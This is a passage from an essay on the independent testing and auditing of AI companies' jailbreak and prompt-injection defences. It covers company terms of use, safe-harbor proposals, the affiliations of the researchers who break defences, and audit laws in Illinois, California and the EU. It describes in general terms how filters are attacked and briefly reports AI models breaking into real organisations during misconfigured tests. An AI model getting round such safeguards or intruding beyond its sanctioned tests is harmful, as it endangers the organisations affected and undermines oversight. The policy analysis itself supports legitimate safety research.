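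Neither method can find people who never started a defense project. Researchers could find them by surveying doctoral students, first asking which projects they had considered and why they dropped them, without mentioning attacks. The survey should then have separate questions about rejection by reviewers, fear of a public break, and doubts that the defense would work. Dropping a project because a quick test broke the defense saves time and shouldn't be counted as harm. The field loses out when people with promising ideas give up because they expect an unfair review or public humiliation.

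## Arranging independent tests of defenses that companies own

Academic researchers can usually test another group's defense by reading the paper, asking for the code and attacking a version that stays the same while they work. Companies seldom allow this with the filters and training that protect their language models, even though millions of people rely on them. This makes the defenses harder for university researchers to test, and the results harder to publish. The companies' own staff and outsiders they choose now do much of the testing.

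### What changes when the defense is a product

An attacker without the code or the weights (the model's internal parameters) can only send inputs and read the answers. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) explains why this makes results hard to interpret. When a product refuses a harmful request, an outsider can't tell whether a filter caught the request, the model declined to answer, or the website cut the answer off, so a failed attack gives little guidance for the next attempt. Researchers often need the model's scores for possible outputs, a copy of the model without its safety training, and a version that doesn't change.

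Outsiders also can't run some of the usual checks on a test. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five warning signs of gradient masking, and three of them involve a gradient attack, which requires the model's weights. An attacker can't start by reproducing the developer's own result, either, if the developer hasn't published the test. Longpre and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no company provided reproducible tests of how well its safeguards worked.

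Rando and colleagues point out that companies also change their products without announcing it, often by adding a filter or training the model against a newly reported attack. Suppose one group reports in January that an attack works 60% of the time, and another group gets 20% in March. The first group may have counted successes too generously, or the company may have blocked that attack or replaced the model. With an academic defense, the second group could run the old code to find out which happened.

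The company's terms of use may forbid the test. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of leading AI companies prohibited independent research into most of the sensitive flaws. A company can enforce such terms by closing the researcher's account or suing, and some researchers had already lost accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. Thorough testing probably increases the risk because it involves many forbidden requests. Nasr and colleagues allowed 800 attempts per test case, so 100 cases could take up to 80,000 requests.

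These risks also affect what people choose to study. According to Longpre and colleagues, researchers may pick milder attacks, test text instead of more provocative images, or share their findings only with people they know. Many wait to see what happens to others first. This account comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues in early 2024, so it shows that experienced researchers were worried about losing access, but not how many projects they gave up.

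Another difficulty is that a company may never make a claim precise enough to refute. Zhang points out that company defenses rarely appear in the literature, whereas an academic who breaks a company's product can publish the result. Zhang's evidence is one survey of ways to copy models that run on users' devices, which identified no industry defense against several of the attacks it covered.

As Zhang says, this doesn't prove that no such defenses exist. Zhang's remark is about one area, but companies that sell other products have just as little reason to publish their defenses.

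### Getting the result past reviewers

There seem to be no published acceptance rates for attacks on company products. The objections in this table are inferences from how reviewers judge other papers.

| Problem with the product | What a reviewer may object to | What the authors can do |
|---|---|---|
| No code or weights | Nobody can tell which part of the defense failed | Repeat the attack on a public defense of the same type |
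| Silent updates | The result may be out of date, and nobody can reproduce it | Record dates and versions, and keep every output |
| Terms that forbid attacks | The authors may have broken the rules or avoided the serious cases | Ask the company for written permission |
| No precise claim | It isn't clear what the attack refutes | Test the product against the company's own published policy |

Updates are particularly awkward during peer review. At NeurIPS, about two months pass between the start of reviewing and the authors' reply. If a reviewer asks for another experiment, the authors may have to run it on a product that has changed since they submitted the paper, and then they can't compare the new result with the old ones.

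Caution about the terms of use can also make a paper less interesting. A team that tests only mild requests to avoid trouble with the company may not meet Rando's criterion that a jailbreak paper should use requests the developer forbids.

When researchers ask for permission to test a defense, the company may refuse, take months to answer, or want to read the paper first. A student who needs a result by the next deadline can instead attack a public model, which requires no permission and makes it much more likely that others can reproduce the work.

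Even so, an attack on a company product can do well if the target is famous or the lesson is general. Readers care about products they use, and Zhang observes that an attack paper can have a clear story in which people trust a system and one of its assumptions proves false. Longpre and colleagues mention studies showing that safeguards could fail in languages with little training data, and that customers could undo safety training through a company's own service for customizing models. Developers learned something about other models from both results, too.

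Nasr and colleagues attacked both Google's proprietary filter, Model Armor, and three public filters, which are small language models trained to distinguish ordinary prompts from known attacks. Other researchers can repeat the attacks on the public filters, and the success against Model Armor shows that the weakness isn't confined to research prototypes. However, the search for attacks received each filter's confidence score and verdict after every attempt, and an attacker who could see neither would have less information to work with.

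Researchers get as little credit for routinely checking a product as for breaking a single academic defense. A hospital that uses a model needs to know whether this month's version is safe. But a conference is unlikely to publish the fifth repeat of an old attack, so someone will have to pay for regular tests.

### Who breaks defenses now

Companies already employ many of the people who do this work. The table gives the author affiliations listed on three papers that each tested many defenses.

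| Paper | Authors | At universities | At OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, 2018 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Tramèr and colleagues, 2020 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | 14 | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Of the nine company researchers in 2025, six were at Google DeepMind, two at OpenAI and one at Anthropic. The share of authors at universities fell from 100% in 2018 to 75% in 2020 and 14% in 2025. The number of university authors hardly changed, but the 2025 paper has many more authors, and most of the additional ones work for companies.

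Three papers are too few to establish a trend for the whole field, and these three are not independent. Carlini worked on all of them, first at Berkeley, then at Google and then at Anthropic. Tramèr was at Stanford in 2020 and is one of the two university authors on the 2025 paper. The table therefore partly tracks the careers of a small group of collaborators. Where they work still matters, because they are some of the most experienced attackers in the field.

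Company staff also ran most of the automated attacks in 2025. Nasr, at OpenAI, trained the models that wrote attacks. Carlini, at Anthropic, ran the gradient attacks, and Chawin Sitawarin, at Google DeepMind, ran the search-based attacks. Two people from HackAPrompt organized the human competition. The paper credits two company researchers with helping to arrange the collaboration between the laboratories, which earlier teams hardly needed to do.

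Some readers will see this as a loss of independence. An employer can decide what its researchers work on, and companies commonly check papers before publication. The public never hears about a break that stays inside the company. The twelve defenses included Model Armor, but not the classifiers and other safeguards that OpenAI and Anthropic add to their own products. Nasr and colleagues say they wanted to cover a wide range of techniques, which is a good enough reason, but a team with no ties to the companies might have started with the most widely used products.

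On the other hand, the laboratories publicly broke their own defenses and those of competitors. Six Google DeepMind researchers co-wrote a paper that defeats a Google product. PromptGuard, another of the twelve defenses, comes from Meta. The authors worked for three rival companies, which probably made it harder for any one of them to slant the results. Company researchers also have computing power and contacts that most students lack.

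How much researchers' affiliations matter depends on what they report. If someone at Google says an attack defeats a Google filter, other people can often check, and it's hard to see why an employee would invent the flaw. If the same person says a month of testing found nothing, readers have to trust that the test was thorough and that the company would have published a failure. The breaks in the 2025 paper are therefore credible despite the authors' employers, but a company's statement that its own staff couldn't break its newest safeguard deserves much more doubt.

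### Payment, access and publication

An independent audit needs testers whom the company doesn't control and who are free to publish what they find. The table shows the usual arrangements for five kinds of testers, although individual agreements differ.

| Testers | Who pays | Who grants access | Who can block publication | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University groups | Universities and grant-makers, sometimes companies | The company, through ordinary accounts or a research program | Nobody directly, but the company can close accounts or threaten to sue | Papers, often with code |
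| Government institutes | Taxpayers | The company, usually by voluntary agreement | The government, and the company if the agreement allows it | Selected results |
| Paid contractors | The company | The company | The company, through the contract | Often a summary in the company's own report |
| Bounty participants | The company, for successful attacks | The company, within the contest rules | The company, if the rules require secrecy | Anything from nothing to a full dataset |
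| Embedded evaluators | The company or an outside funder | The company, which lets them work inside it | Whoever the agreement names | Whatever the agreement allows |

University groups have the most freedom to publish but usually the worst access. Some companies run access programs, but Longpre and colleagues describe a strong impression that applicants to OpenAI's program had better chances if they knew someone at the company. Researchers without such contacts might never get an answer, though this may only be because the companies had too few people reading applications. A group that hopes to be readmitted next year also has a reason not to embarrass the company.

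Contractors can see much more, but the company decides whether to publish their findings. If three of ten commissioned tests break a safeguard and the company releases only the favorable reports, the public will see seven clean results. Together, those reports will be misleading even if each one is honest. Registering each test publicly before it starts would largely solve this, because readers would know that three reports were missing.

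Bounties give people little reason to write up failed attacks, because companies pay for attacks that work. Someone who tries for a week and fails usually earns nothing. If nobody claims the prize, the defense may be strong, or the prize may have been too small to attract good attackers. The company can make the result more informative by publishing how many people took part, how long they spent and what they knew about the defense.

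Government institutes don't depend on the company for money, which makes their reports easier to trust. They can also test for many months without worrying about whether a conference will consider the results new. But they often depend on the company for access, and a government may prefer to keep quiet about a flaw that affects national security.

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests, Anadolu Agency reported. The company also halted external cyber evaluations, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and has since resumed them. Such evaluations mainly measure how well a model can attack computers, not how well its safeguards hold. Halting them was a reasonable precaution, but because the company controls access, its decision alone stopped the outside work,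 and anyone whose project depended on it had to wait.

Embedded evaluators might reduce or increase this dependence. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting third-party evaluators work inside it. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI. An evaluator inside the company can see which filter blocked an attack, test a fixed version and notice when the defense changes. That would remove most of the technical obstacles outsiders face.

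But both pledges are voluntary, and an evaluator who works in the company's offices every day may find it harder to publish bad news about people they know. For the arrangement to count as independent, the agreement should let evaluators choose their own attacks and publish their conclusions without the company's approval, though the company could have a fixed period to repair a dangerous flaw before publication. The company also shouldn't be able to remove an evaluator for finding a flaw.

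### Protecting researchers who aren't invited

Outsiders can also test a product without an agreement if the company promises not to punish them for it. In March 2024, Longpre and 22 colleagues proposed two such promises for people who test a company's products in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The company would promise not to sue them for the testing, which the researchers called a legal safe harbor, and not to suspend their accounts for it, which they called a technical safe harbor.

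The technical part is harder to design, because a researcher testing a safeguard and a criminal trying to get past it send similar requests. The proposal offers two ways to tell them apart. Companies could let trusted universities or nonprofits decide who gets a protected account, or they could keep suspending suspicious accounts and give researchers a transparent way to appeal. Approval in advance lets researchers start without worrying about suspension, but it could exclude capable people who don't belong to a recognized institution. Anyone can appeal, but a suspended researcher may miss a deadline while waiting for an answer.

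Ordinary computer security has already dealt with part of this problem. After years of legal threats against researchers, the US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. That policy applies only to criminal charges, so a company can still sue a researcher or close their account. It also covers only research into security flaws, and lawyers could dispute whether a chatbot that can be made to write something harmful has one. Longpre and colleagues extend their definition of good-faith research to include research into any behavior that the company's usage policy forbids.

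In a follow-up, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting flaws and called for disclosure programs that cover more than traditional security bugs. They also wanted a way to send reports to every developer whose products might be affected. This would help with jailbreaks, since an attack found on one model often works on others. At present, a researcher who reports an attack to one company may have to find the right person to contact at each of the others.

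People with bad intentions might call themselves researchers. The proposal limits that risk by protecting only those who follow the disclosure rules, and a company could still act against someone who used or sold what they found. The greater limitation is that a safe harbor removes only the threat of punishment. It doesn't provide the code, the weights or an old version of the product, so another group may still be unable to reproduce the result. Companies could help by keeping dated versions of both the model and its filters available to researchers for a year.

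### What the law will require

Illinois has passed the strongest audit requirement in the United States. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, report that Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The requirement starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first meets those conditions, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require independent audits.

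These auditors will have access that university researchers lack. Companies must give them all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, bars companies and auditors from having a financial interest in each other and bars payment that depends on the result. It also lets the company require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copies.

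However, the auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not whether its defenses work. The law requires a company to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow it. A company could satisfy the auditor with a safeguard that a skilled attacker could quickly break, provided it had tested the safeguard as it promised to in its framework. The Senate's version doesn't mention adaptive attacks. It requires companies to describe their approach to third-party testing of their safeguards, but sets no standard for those tests.

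Researchers may be able to influence that standard. The Senate's version requires companies to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks, and auditors to follow accepted auditing standards and best practices. If standards bodies adopted academic guidelines that call for adaptive attacks, an auditor would have good grounds to ask why a company had used only a static test set, even if the company didn't care about conference papers.

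The law also covers only catastrophic risks, which must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. An attack that plants instructions in a web page and causes an AI assistant to leak one user's emails is far below that threshold. Most of the damage that prompt-injection defenses are meant to prevent would therefore fall outside the audit.

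Illinois requires a company to publish a summary and a redacted copy of its audit report within 30 days of receiving it, as Levi and colleagues explain. Under the Senate's version, a company may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. Details of a working attack would probably qualify for redaction. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue.

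The Senate's version also prohibits a company from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This might make independent breaks more useful. If a university group published a reliable attack on a safeguard meant to stop a company's model from helping with biological weapons, the company would have more trouble defending it as reasonable to keep calling the safeguard robust.

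California took a different approach by regulating the auditors. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on September 9, 2026. SB 813 sets out how outside organizations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors, which the state must open by January 1, 2029. From that date, unregistered people may not offer, sell or conduct the audits the law covers.

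According to the legislative summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must not seek or accept a job with the company while they are auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. The longer ban would have been better protection, since an auditor who hopes to be hired soon after the audit has a reason to be lenient during it. The auditor's report goes to the company, and the summary doesn't mention a duty to publish it or any particular kind of attack.

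The European Union comes closest to requiring attacks. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave, but it doesn't require outsiders to do the testing. Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for these models to help show that they comply. The code calls for independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already judged safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none.

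The code also calls for safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure such as jailbreaking. It includes a form of safe harbor, under which companies that sign the code agree not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules. The companies may normally delay publication of the findings for no more than 30 business days after learning of them. These terms are much better than most contractors get, but they apply to evaluators who receive access under the code, and companies set the criteria for choosing them.

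| Rule | Must outsiders test or audit? | Does it require adaptive attacks? | What must the company publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, a yearly compliance audit from 2028 | No | A summary and a redacted report |
| California AB 1405 | No, it regulates the auditors | No | Nothing, according to the legislative summary |
| EU AI Act | No, the company may do its own adversarial testing | Not by name | No general duty to publish test results |
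| EU code of practice | Yes, with exceptions | Not by name, though safeguards must withstand jailbreaking | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks |

Regulators could require audits that use adaptive attacks without making anything dangerous public. The auditor could give the working attacks only to the company and publish how often the attacks succeeded, how many attempts each one took, what the testers knew, and which version they attacked. Customers could then compare products, and the next year's auditor could check whether the repairs had worked.
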